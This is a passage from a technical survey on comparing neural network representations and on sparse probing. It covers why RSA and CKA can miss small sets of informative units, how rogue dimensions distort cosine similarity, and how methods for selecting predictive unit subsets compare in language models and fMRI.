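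*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later perspective paper, puts the easy feature's share of the variance in the last hidden layer at over 50% and the hard feature's at about 5%. CKA squares these shares, so the tenfold gap becomes a hundredfold one. If the rest of the variance is spread thinly across many directions, deleting the hard feature's direction would leave CKA at about 0.995, while deleting the easy feature's direction would lower it to about 0.1.

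Lampinen and colleagues saw the same imbalance when they kept only the layer's top principal components. With two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks that had learned more easy features, the hard feature was in still lower-ranked components.

The network used the hard feature despite its small share. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the typical activations with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input and did not affect its answer about the other feature, except when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one.

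RSA was misleading for these networks. Networks that had learned both features looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. The first comparison is the clearest case of high similarity with different information, because only one network in each pair had learned the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. When each network learned several features, those trained only on hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like other networks with exactly the same training as their own. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

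Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. A sparse probe for the hard feature may therefore need a second unit to subtract out the easy one. Suppose a unit's activation is $3e + h$, where the easy feature $e$ and the hard feature $h$ are each $+1$ or $-1$. The unit then takes the values −4 and 2 when $h = -1$, and −2 and 4 when $h = +1$, so the best single threshold for $h$ is right only 75% of the time. If a second unit equals $e$, a two-unit probe can subtract three times its activation from the first and recover $h$ perfectly. Ranking units one at a time could miss this pair, since the second unit carries no information about $h$ on its own.

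Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance. Hard features can also have several intermediate codes. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". When the hard feature came first and the analysis counted all such codes, the imbalance disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.

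The bias doesn't always favour the easy feature. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) slightly favoured the hard one. In small transformers, simpler features mostly explained more variance just before the output, but in an earlier part of transformers trained on nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance. The safer conclusion is that the variance a feature explains is a poor guide to its importance.

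These experiments give more direct evidence about small subsets of units than the BERT deletions do, because the experimenters measured single units and knew which information was there. Complex features also tended to have sparser representations, which is consistent with fewer units carrying them. But the networks were tiny, and nobody searched them for the smallest subset that predicts the hard feature.

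Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better similarity score would solve the problem on its own. A score that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal, and in the two-feature network all but two dimensions must be irrelevant to the output. In the 2024 paper, they point out that sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite activations in terms of a larger set of features, may also be biased towards high-variance features. Training penalises squared errors, so reproducing these features reduces the penalty more.

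### A few coordinates that dominate cosine

The rogue dimensions described earlier cause the opposite distortion, because their large values can make almost any two inputs look alike. *All Bark and No Bite* measures how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between two tokens, averaged over 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, an older language model with 768 coordinates per layer, a single coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

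A large constant value would push every cosine towards 1, but the more similar pairs might still score higher. The study therefore removed the leading coordinates and checked how well the new cosines explained the variation in the old ones. With one coordinate removed, they explained only 3% of it in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. For word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, they still explained 99% with five removed.

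The rogue dimensions affected the models' predictions far less than they affected cosine similarity. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities. Still, removing one rogue dimension often changed predictions more than removing an ordinary coordinate did.

The remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities between words then agreed better with human ratings in every model, except in BERT's early layers. Final layers, which had looked much worse than middle layers, now did about as well. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates also had very high variance.

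The problem affects some models more than others. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) examined 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. GPT-2 was the extreme case. One coordinate held 41% of its variance, and the mean cosine between random sentences was 0.996. For the nine models in which one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, comparing the rank order of coordinates instead of their values improved the correlation with the datasets' similarity labels by 0.053 on average. For the other ten, which included most of the models fine-tuned for comparing sentences, no alternative beat cosine by a useful margin.

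Parupudi also tested whether the dominant directions were responsible. In the nine affected models, removing the top ten principal directions raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42 and eliminated 87% of the best alternative's advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only about 10% of it. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the top directions contain other information too, but the comparison with random directions makes the explanation convincing.

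The average cosine between different prompts varies a lot among newer language models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports values of around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model, using only the last token of each prompt. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) instead averaged over all tokens in Qwen2 and Phi-3 and got a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones. A single early token with enormous activations caused this, and the study had to leave out the first position to get usable scores.

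This is direct evidence that one to five coordinates, those with the largest activations, can control a whole-layer score. It doesn't show that a few units with ordinary activations hold a property, and standardising wouldn't reveal them if they did, as the toy layer showed.

### Populations that match as a whole but not unit by unit

Neuroscientists distinguish between decoding (what one can read from a whole population of neurons) and encoding (how each neuron responds to different stimuli). In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed the encoding while keeping the decoding nearly constant.

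In one experiment, small image networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. Some had an extra training term that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike, which produced groups of digit specialists. Both kinds of network classified about 98% of digits correctly. Over 20 seeds, the extra term hardly changed similarity to the ordinary networks: RSA was 0.958 without it and 0.961 with it, and CKA was 0.976 in both cases.

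To compare the organisation of the neurons, Bertram and colleagues treated each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses to the stimuli. They then used Gromov–Wasserstein distance to measure how well the distances among one network's neurons could match those among another's. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The networks with specialists were also slightly less accurate at recognising heavily blurred digits, averaging 28% compared with 32%.

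This experiment is directly relevant to whether an encoding is localised. RSA and CKA could not distinguish networks with digit specialists from networks whose neurons responded to many digits, as one would expect from scores that ignore rotations. A sparse probe would probably need fewer units in the networks with specialists, although Bertram and colleagues didn't train one. The experiment is less relevant to missing information, because both kinds of network still encoded which digit they were shown. The extra training term also changed how sharply neurons responded and how they connected, so the grouping alone may not explain the difference on blurred images.

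A second set of experiments compared subsets of neurons with the full population in recordings from the mouse retina and primary visual cortex. In both regions, RSA and CKA were close to their maximum with only 5% of the neurons, even when those neurons were chosen at random. That is about 57 of 1,139 neurons in the retina and 32 of 630 in the cortex.

The researchers then compared subsets of about 100 neurons that covered the full range of response types with subsets drawn from a few narrow groups. The correlation-based scores stayed near their maximum for both. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each response according to the other responses most similar to it, could be much less accurate on the narrow subsets. In one dataset from the primary visual cortex, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20. This is the closest result here to the toy layer, because the subsets differed in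 which units they included, and a test using labels showed a loss that RSA and CKA did not. However, the drop was particularly large, and it comes from a single dataset of mouse neurons.

Bertram and colleagues found the same insensitivity of RSA and CKA in a vision transformer, but this evidence is weaker. They treated each combination of token and coordinate as a neuron and kept only the 2,000 most active of about 151,000. This selection could easily have excluded a property held in units with modest activations.

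In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared whole-layer scores with a unit-level score in language models. The unit-level score matches each unit in one layer with the most strongly correlated unit in another, then averages these correlations. They found that different architectures could have similar layers even when their individual units differed. The unit-level score depends on the axes, but because it is an average, it would fall only to about 0.995 if the toy layer lost its five property units.

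### Can a corrected score recover what matters?

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) are more optimistic about whole-layer comparisons. Their *Contravariance Theory* in effect replies to this kind of criticism, at least for networks that solve the same hard task without redundant units.

They first separate the part of RSA that reflects the task from the part that doesn't. If one network has three copies of a unit and another has one, both can do the same computation, but the extra copies change the distances between inputs. Building on Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, they show that a layer's similarity table is the sum of a task-relevant core and a remainder caused by such irrelevant differences. The remainder can be large enough to make networks that compute the same function look arbitrarily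 different. They prove analogous results for linear CKA.

They also prove that, under suitable conditions, matching layers must have matching units. Suppose a linear map (plus a constant shift) takes one network's activations to the other's at two adjacent layers. Suppose also that the task can't be solved unless at least $m$ of the $d$ units in the earlier layer make real use of their nonlinearity. Then

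$$\text{share of units with a match} \;\geq\; \frac{m}{d},$$

where a match is a single unit in the other network with the same activations up to rescaling. The reason is that each nonlinearity bends the activations along its own axis. If the axes didn't match, the next layers would no longer be linearly related.

This result and the digit experiment, where the scores matched but the units didn't, can both be right. Recognising handwritten digits is an easy task that may leave room for many different arrangements of units, and the extra training term favoured one of them. The similarity scores were also high but not perfect. Which of the two situations language models are in is still an open question. Yamins and Nayebi think $m/d$ is often moderate or high in real networks, partly because larger models keep improving, but they leave measuring it to future work. For transformers, their result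 covers MLP neurons and attention heads but not residual-stream coordinates, which fits the earlier evidence on which axes are meaningful.

Even if their assumptions hold, the correction keeps equivalent networks from looking different, but it does not address the toy layer's problem, which is that a damaged layer looks almost intact. Correcting for duplicates could make this worse. If the five copies of the property unit became one unit with a variance of 1, deleting it would leave CKA at about 0.9995 instead of 0.988. The theorem for imperfect matches has a similar limitation, because it guarantees only that a certain share of the units match approximately. In a layer of 4,096 units, that share could be 99.9% with five units unmatched.

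## Algorithms that search for a predictive subset of units

Whole-layer scores can't point to the units that carry a property, but a researcher with labels for the property can search for them. The task is to choose the $k$ of a layer's $d$ units that best predict the label. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, define the best subset as

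$$C^\star = \operatorname*{argmax}_{|C|\le k}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\big(z^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $h_C$ contains only the activations of the units in $C$, $\theta_C$ are the parameters of a probe trained on those units, and the sum runs over texts outside the training set. A layer of BERT base has 768 units and therefore about 2.2 trillion subsets of size five. Training a probe on each would take 70 years at a thousand probes per second. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of units.

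Most methods therefore take shortcuts, some by evaluating each unit alone and others by evaluating units in combination. With either approach, the researcher usually trains a new probe on the $k$ selected units and tests it on held-out texts.

### Scoring each unit on its own

The simplest score compares a unit's average activation on texts with the property ($P$) and texts without it ($N$):

$$s_j = \left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} h_{ij} - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} h_{ij}\right|.$$

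Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this ranking Probeless because it uses no classifier. For a property with more than two values, they sum the differences over all pairs of values. Computing the ranking requires only one pass over the activations and a sort.

The raw difference between class averages depends on a unit's scale. Suppose one unit's class averages are 1 apart with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and another's are 0.5 apart with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first unit ranks higher, but a threshold on it classifies only 52% of examples correctly, compared with over 99% for the second. The F-statistic avoids this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them. Another remedy is to standardise every unit first, which the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP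 Models* (2021) recommends for probing methods in general because the units' variances differ so much between layers.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(z; h_j) = H(z) - H(z \mid h_j),$$

where $H$ is entropy. In practice, researchers estimate it from how the labels mix among texts with similar activations, which takes longer than averaging. It can detect relationships that averages miss. For example, a unit might be 0 for French and equally often $+1$ or $-1$ for other languages. The class averages are the same, yet the activation determines the label completely. A linear probe can't make full use of this unit, though, because no single threshold on it exceeds 75% accuracy when half of the texts are French.

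All these scores are computed for each unit separately, so they can miss a pair like the earlier one, where the second unit is useful only for subtracting the easy feature from the first.

### Using the weights of a trained probe

A dense linear probe considers all units at once, so the size of each unit's weight is another possible ranking. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, a 2019 paper, introduced this method for language models as linguistic correlation analysis. The researcher trains a probe on the whole layer, sorts the units by $|w_j|$ and keeps the top $k$. Training minimises

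$$-\sum_n \log P\big(z^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)}\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2 .$$

Linguistic correlation analysis uses both penalties, a combination called elastic-net regression. Setting $\lambda_2$ to zero gives L1 regression (lasso), and setting $\lambda_1$ to zero gives L2 regression (ridge).

The L1 penalty produces exact zeros because its slope is the same for small weights as for large ones. A weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction loss at a rate greater than $\lambda_1$. The slope of the L2 penalty, $2\lambda_2 w_j$, shrinks to zero as the weight does, so ridge regression makes weights small but rarely exactly zero.

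The penalties also have different effects on duplicate units. Suppose five identical units together need a total weight of 1. Under L1, every way of dividing that weight among them gives the same penalty, so the probe may put it all on one copy and none on the rest. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, since five weights of 0.2 give a sum of squares of 0.2, while a single weight of 1 gives 1. Each copy then ranks below an unrelated unit with a weight of 0.3, even if the property depends mostly on the duplicates. Elastic net also tends to keep duplicates together, but it often leaves small weights on many units, with no clear cut-off between chosen and rejected ones.

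L1 selection also tends to keep irrelevant features, as Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) showed on artificial data in *Sparse Classification*. Only 30 of 1,000 features determined the label. With enough examples, lasso found all 30, but when validation accuracy determined the number of features, it also included irrelevant ones, however many examples it had. Lasso shrinks useful weights along with useless ones, so good predictions require a weaker penalty, which lets irrelevant features in. In a test on 1,145 lung cancer patients, lasso used 171 of 14,858 genes to tell two tumour types apart. An exact search used 50 and predicted almost as well, with an AUC of 0.982 compared with lasso's 0.987.

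### Adding one unit at a time with a Gaussian classifier

Greedy selection starts with the single most predictive unit, then repeatedly adds the unit that most improves prediction. Choosing 50 of 768 units this way requires evaluating $768 + 767 + \dots + 719$ subsets, or about 37,000. Training a new probe for each subset is impractical if the probe needs many passes over the data.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining by modelling the activations themselves. For each value $v$ of the property, such as past or present tense, they fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ over all 768 units. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value from any subset $C$:

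$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C},\, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v',C},\, \Sigma_{v',C})}.$$

To get the classifier for a subset, one deletes the entries of $\mu_v$ and the rows and columns of $\Sigma_v$ that belong to other units, so a single round of fitting is enough for every subset. At each step, the method adds the unit that most increases the log-likelihood of held-out labels. A prior keeps the covariance matrices usable when there are fewer examples than units.

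The method works poorly on units whose activations don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Adding a unit can't reduce the true information about a property, but the method's estimate often falls once enough units are added, because the model fits the new ones badly. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) confirms this problem and instead trains a single probe whose parameters are shared across all subsets of units. That probe estimated information far better when there were many units, although the Gaussian classifier tended to be more accurate.

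A separate limitation is that the greedy search covers every subset of size one but a shrinking fraction of the larger ones. Antverg and Belinkov saw signs of this when they gave one method's chosen units to another method's classifier. With few units, a linear probe did better on those chosen by the Gaussian method than on those with the largest weights in a linear probe, but with more units the result reversed. They attribute the reversal to both the greedy search and the Gaussian assumption.

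### Removing units step by step

Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues used for most of their larger sweeps, starts by training a probe on many units. It keeps the units with the largest absolute weights, retrains the probe on them, and repeats. A schedule might go from 256 units to 128, then 64, and so on down to 1. Each step requires one training run, and a single sweep gives a probe for every $k$ in the schedule.

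Retraining after weaker units are removed helps because the remaining units' weights change. But a removed unit can't return, even if it would be useful in a smaller subset. Duplicate units are also at risk of removal, since each may have a small weight early on.

### Optimal sparse probing

An exact search doesn't have to try every subset. The cutting-plane method of Bertsimas and colleagues represents a subset by a vector $s$ with a 1 for each chosen unit and a 0 for each other unit. The quantity to minimise is the training loss of the best probe on that subset, including an L2 penalty:

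$$c(s) = \min_{w,b}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i,\, w\cdot h_{i,s} + b) + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\|w\|^2 .$$

They prove that $c$ is convex if one also allows fractional entries in $s$. A tangent plane at any point therefore never lies above the true loss, so

$$c(s) \;\geq\; c(s_t) + \nabla c(s_t)\cdot(s - s_t).$$

The slope for unit $j$ is $-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(\alpha\cdot X_j)^2$, where $X_j$ lists the unit's activations on the training texts and $\alpha$ has one number per text, larger when the probe does badly on that text. The formula also applies to units outside the current subset, so one trained probe indicates which other units might help.

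The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a plausible subset, such as one chosen by lasso.
2. Train a probe on it and compute its loss and slopes, which define a plane.
3. Find the subset for which the highest of all planes so far is lowest. This value is a lower bound on the loss of every allowed subset.
4. Train a probe on the new subset. If its loss equals the bound, no subset can do better and the search ends. Otherwise, add its plane and return to step 3.

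On the artificial data with 1,000 features and few examples, the search needed thousands of cutting planes and hit its three-minute limit. With many examples, it needed fewer than twenty and finished in a few seconds. It usually found the best subset early and spent most of the remaining time proving that no better subset existed.

The guarantee covers training loss at one penalty strength, not accuracy on new texts. The penalty strength matters because Gurnee and colleagues often had to set a strong L2 penalty to make the search finish quickly. With a very strong penalty, the probe's weights are close to zero and $\alpha$ depends only on the labels. For balanced classes, the slope of unit $j$ is then proportional to the square of its difference in class means, so the exact search gives the same subset as the simplest ranking.

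### A pair that defeats one-at-a-time ranking

Suppose unit A equals the property ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and unit B is the same noise alone:

$$A = z + \varepsilon, \qquad B = \varepsilon, \qquad A - B = z .$$

A threshold on unit A alone predicts the property with about 69% accuracy, and one on unit B alone gives 50%. Subtracting B from A removes the noise, so a probe that uses both units is 100% accurate. But any method that ranks units one at a time puts B at the bottom, because its difference in class means and its mutual information with the label are both zero.

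Now add ten units that each give 75% accuracy alone, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Call them C units. The methods choose different pairs:

| Method, with $k=2$ | Units chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in class means | A and one C | 80% |
| F-statistic or mutual information | two C | 83% |
| Greedy selection | two C | 83% |
| Weights of a dense probe, weak penalty | A and B | 100% |
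| Adaptive thresholding, weak penalty | A and B | 100% |
| Exact search, weak penalty | A and B | 100% |

Greedy selection begins with a C unit because it is the best single unit. Another C unit then helps more than A does, and B doesn't help until A is in the subset, so the method adds all ten C units, then A, then B. It needs twelve units to reach 100%, although A and B alone would be enough. If A and B were the only units, greedy selection would find the pair immediately.

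A dense probe with enough data and a weak penalty gives A and B large weights of opposite sign and gives the C units weights near zero. This changes as an L1 penalty gets stronger, because the last units to keep nonzero weights are those that individually correlate best with the label. The best single unit in this layer is a C unit, but the best pair is A and B. A single ranking therefore cannot give the best subset for both $k=1$ and $k=2$, because its top two units always include its top one.

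At least one unit in such a pair must have an average that differs between the classes, because if both had equal class averages, every weighted sum of them would too. But the difference can be very small relative to the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 20 instead of 2, A alone gives only 52% accuracy, while A and B together still give 100%.

### How the methods compare on language models

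Gurnee and colleagues tested several methods on over 100 properties and seven Pythia models. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that have the property) and recall (the share of texts with the property that the probe flags). For each property and model, they took the best layer.

| Method | F1, $k=1$ | F1, $k=5$ | F1, $k=8$ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
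| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in class means | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The simplest method comes within two points of the best one at every size in the table. Noise-cancelling pairs might be rare in these models, but the experiment couldn't have found many of them. To save time, the researchers first reduced each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in class means, and to 50 for optimal sparse probing. Unit B would probably have been removed at this step. The exact search can guarantee the best subset only among those 50 neurons, and even then it often reached its one-minute limit at larger $k$.

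They recommend the difference in means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of $k$, and optimal sparse probing when a guarantee is needed. A researcher who suspects noise cancellation should skip the filter, or at least add units that correlate strongly with the ones already found. For example, the correlation between A and B is 0.89.

The units found also depend on the method. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the lists of top BERT units from six methods. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of units on both divided by the number on at least one. A method's average overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 for Gaussian selection to 0.27 for Probeless, compared with 0.02 for random lists.

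### Blind spots in brain-imaging methods

Neuroscientists face the same search problem with fMRI, which records activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, Cox and Rogers (2021) tested four common methods on a simulated brain for which they knew the right answer.

Cox and Rogers trained a small network to reproduce 72 input patterns from two categories. Some input and output units were weakly but consistently more active for one category. The hidden units connecting these inputs and outputs encoded the category jointly, and a given hidden unit could favour either category or neither, depending on the training run. Other units responded to the patterns without encoding the category, or did nothing. They trained the network ten times from different starting weights, treated each copy as a participant and added noise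 to imitate a scanner.

They then assigned the units to places in an imaginary brain, using two layouts for the same networks. The localised layout put informative hidden units together, at the same place in every participant. The dispersed layout spread them over four distant regions, mixed them with other units and shuffled them within each region. "Localised" here refers to physical position, not to how few units carry a property.

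| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate test of each unit | the informative input and output units | the informative hidden units in both layouts |
| Searchlight, best size | half of the input and output units, and almost all hidden units in the localised layout | the hidden units in the dispersed layout |
| L1 decoding | three informative units, with no false alarms | nearly all the others |
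| L2 decoding | above-chance accuracy, using every unit | which units were informative |

The univariate test averages over participants at each position, so if a hidden unit favours one category in some networks and the other category in others, the effects cancel. A researcher studying a single language model doesn't average in this way and so avoids this problem. However, the test still can't detect units that are only informative together.

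L1 and L2 decoding had similar accuracy on held-out patterns, 57% and 59%, but gave opposite impressions of how many units mattered. L2 gave every unit some weight, and the units with the largest weights were no more likely than chance to be informative. It would be wrong to conclude from the L1 result that three units carry the category, or from the L2 result that all of them do. The low accuracies show that the simulation was very noisy, so the exact counts would differ elsewhere.

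Cox and Rogers' method, SOS LASSO, found almost all the informative hidden units in both layouts and reached 68% accuracy. It fits all participants together and penalizes weights less if they are in the same group of neighbouring voxels. In *Sparse Overlapping Sets Lasso for Multitask Learning*, Rao, Cox and colleagues give an example with weights of 3, 4 and 7. The penalty is 22.6 if all three are in one group, and 26 if 3 and 4 are in one group and 7 is in another. The L1 penalty alone would be 14 in both cases.

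In real scans of ten people looking at faces, places and objects, the established methods placed face information at the back of the brain. SOS LASSO found it in all four lobes, and its accuracy stayed very high after the researchers removed the standard face and place areas from the data.

### Layers have no neighbourhoods to search

A searchlight centres a small sphere on each voxel, trains a classifier on the voxels inside it and records the accuracy at the central voxel. Jolly and Chang (2021), in *Multivariate spatial feature selection in fMRI*, describe this as subset selection in which the voxels' coordinates and the sphere's radius determine the subsets. This reduces the number of subsets to test from trillions to one per voxel, but the method can only find combinations of voxels that lie close together.

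Neurons in an MLP layer have no such positions. Shuffling them and rearranging the rows and columns of the neighbouring weight matrices to match leaves the model's function unchanged, so neurons 17 and 18 are no more related than neurons 17 and 3,000. A searchlight over seven consecutive neurons would therefore test arbitrary groups of seven. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, two particular neurons have only a 0.3% chance of falling into the same window.

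The grouping in SOS LASSO has the same problem, although Rao and colleagues allow groups based on any kind of similarity. In a transformer, one could try grouping neurons with correlated activations. If the groups don't help prediction, tuning can remove their influence, which leaves ordinary lasso.

### Searching again after removing the first units

Iterated LASSO needs no neighbourhoods. It repeatedly fits an L1 probe, records the units with non-zero weights and removes them from the data before fitting the next probe. This addresses a problem in brain decoding that Gramfort, Varoquaux and Thirion point out, where the most predictive sparse model may leave out relevant regions because they duplicate information from regions already included. A natural place to stop is when held-out accuracy is no longer above chance. A final ridge probe on all the recorded units can then estimate how much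 each contributes.

In the toy layer with five identical property units, each round might find one of them. The sixth probe would then perform at chance, and the researcher would have found all five units instead of one. The number of successful rounds also roughly indicates how redundantly the layer stores the property.

Li, Colón and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, applied iterated lasso to brain scans of eight people viewing faces, places and objects. It found signals in about 8% of voxels and classified held-out images with 98% accuracy. *Are Faces, Places, and Objects Encoded in the Same Locations* reports a lower accuracy, 83.5%, for another analysis of eight people that used nested cross-validation to separate tuning from testing. Ordinary lasso reached 86.4% in that analysis with fewer voxels, so the extra rounds revealed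 more of the voxels that carried information but didn't improve prediction.

Removing selected units can also break up useful combinations. Suppose a layer contains A, B and an exact copy of A. If the first round selects and removes A and B, the copy loses B, the only unit that could cancel its noise. The copy then gives 69% accuracy in the next round, even though it was as useful as A. Low accuracy in later rounds therefore does not prove that the remaining units were unimportant.

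### Reading a curve of accuracy against k

Researchers often train probes for a range of $k$ and plot accuracy against $k$. The curve is hard to interpret without at least a dense probe and probes on $k$ random units for comparison.

The dense probe indicates how well the property can be read linearly from the whole layer. If its accuracy is 95% and a probe on five units reaches 94%, a small subset is nearly enough. If five units reach 60% and accuracy keeps rising up to several hundred units, the search has found no small subset. With limited data, a probe on many units can overfit, so accuracy on new texts may rise with $k$ and then fall, and a probe on fewer units may score higher than the dense probe. Bertsimas and colleagues choose the $k$ that does best on validation data. The chosen probe's final score should come from a third set of texts, because the validation texts were used to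 choose $k$.

Random units are a more demanding comparison than 50% accuracy, as results from Fan and colleagues show. They averaged the accuracy of unregularised linear probes over all parts of speech and all layers of BERT:

| Units used | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weights in a ridge probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

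With $k=100$ of 768 units, ridge-selected units give 98% accuracy and random units give 92%, so the 98% is not strong evidence of a special subset. At $k=30$ the gap is 14 points rather than 6. Evidence for a localised encoding should therefore come from small values of $k$. Fan and colleagues attribute the high accuracy of random units to memorisation by the probe, though many units carrying the same information would have a similar effect.

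For properties with unequal classes, the plot also needs the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got slightly over 65% on Latin grammar, where such guessing averages 65%.

Antverg and Belinkov add a curve for the reversed ranking, which uses the lowest-ranked units first. They compared rankings and classifiers for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of these, the top units always beat random ones, which always beat the bottom ones. In most of the others, one classifier did better with random or bottom-ranked units than another did with its own top units. Comparing curves from different classifiers can therefore make a bad ranking look good, so a fair comparison uses the same classifier and changes only the units.

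A jump in the curve has several possible explanations. For A and B, adding the second unit raises accuracy from 69% to 100%. A property that combines simpler ones can also produce a jump. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players, which a layer might represent with separate units for being alive, being female and playing soccer. The three units together would predict the combination well even without superposition, although any one of them alone would predict it badly.

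The point where the curve levels off is at most an upper limit on the number of units needed to predict the property. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' greedy search, accuracy levelled off at around 35 units for grammatical properties in BERT's last layer, and at around 10 for fastText, an older set of word vectors. A better search might reach the same accuracy with fewer units. In the layer with A, B and the C units, two units matched the accuracy that greedy selection needed twelve to reach.

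## What sparse probes have found in language models

Researchers first ran these searches on a large scale with BERT and similar models, mostly looking for grammatical properties. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, pooled the 9,984 units in all 13 layers of BERT base (counting the embeddings as a layer) and ranked them by their weights in an elastic-net probe. They then trained new probes on the top-ranked units, adding 1% of the network at a time, until accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of a single probe trained on all the units.

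| Task | Units needed | Accuracy with those units | Accuracy with all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Type of meaning, such as location or event | 400 (4%) | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 1,000 (10%) | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Each word's role in the sentence structure | 1,500 (15%) | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Within each task, some labels took far fewer units than others. Interjections and the particle "to" needed few units in every model tested, while plural proper nouns needed many. Information about sentence structure was the most spread out across units. When the researchers kept only the top fifth of the units in a trained probe and set the rest to zero, accuracy on sentence structure was 75%, compared with 71% for a random fifth. For parts of speech, the top fifth gave 90% and a random fifth gave 28%.

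Torroba Hennigen and colleagues searched the last layer of multilingual BERT for grammatical attributes in 36 languages. Two units largely separated the English past tense from the present. On average, though, the two best units supplied only about 15% of the information needed to determine an attribute. The two best units in fastText supplied about 31%, but with 50 units the gap between the models shrank to five points.

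In the transformers, most of these units are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. The counts show how few of these coordinates are enough to predict a grammatical property, but with better axes, even fewer might be enough.

### Over 100 properties in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues searched MLP neurons instead, where there is more reason to expect single units to correspond to properties. They tested over 100 properties in ten groups, including nine European languages, nine programming languages, the source of a document, parts of speech and other grammatical labels, LaTeX features, 21 compound words, and facts about people, such as occupation. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, property and layer, they used adaptive thresholding to produce probes with $k$ falling from 256 to 1. Their main comparison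 used the layer with the best F1 score on held-out data.

With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

A probe that flags every example gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the examples have the property, as in the data on people's sex, but only about 0.2 if one in nine does, as in the language data. A score of 0.7 would therefore be poor on the sex data but respectable on the language data, so comparing scores between groups of properties requires some care.

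For languages and programming languages, each input to the probe was a neuron's average activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. For facts about people, the probe read only the tokens of the surname, and for compound words only the last token. A neuron that responds only to French nouns would still have a higher average on French passages, so it could be mistaken for one that responds to French in general. To check for this, the team then recorded the activations of the most promising neurons token by token.

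### Single neurons for French and for Go code

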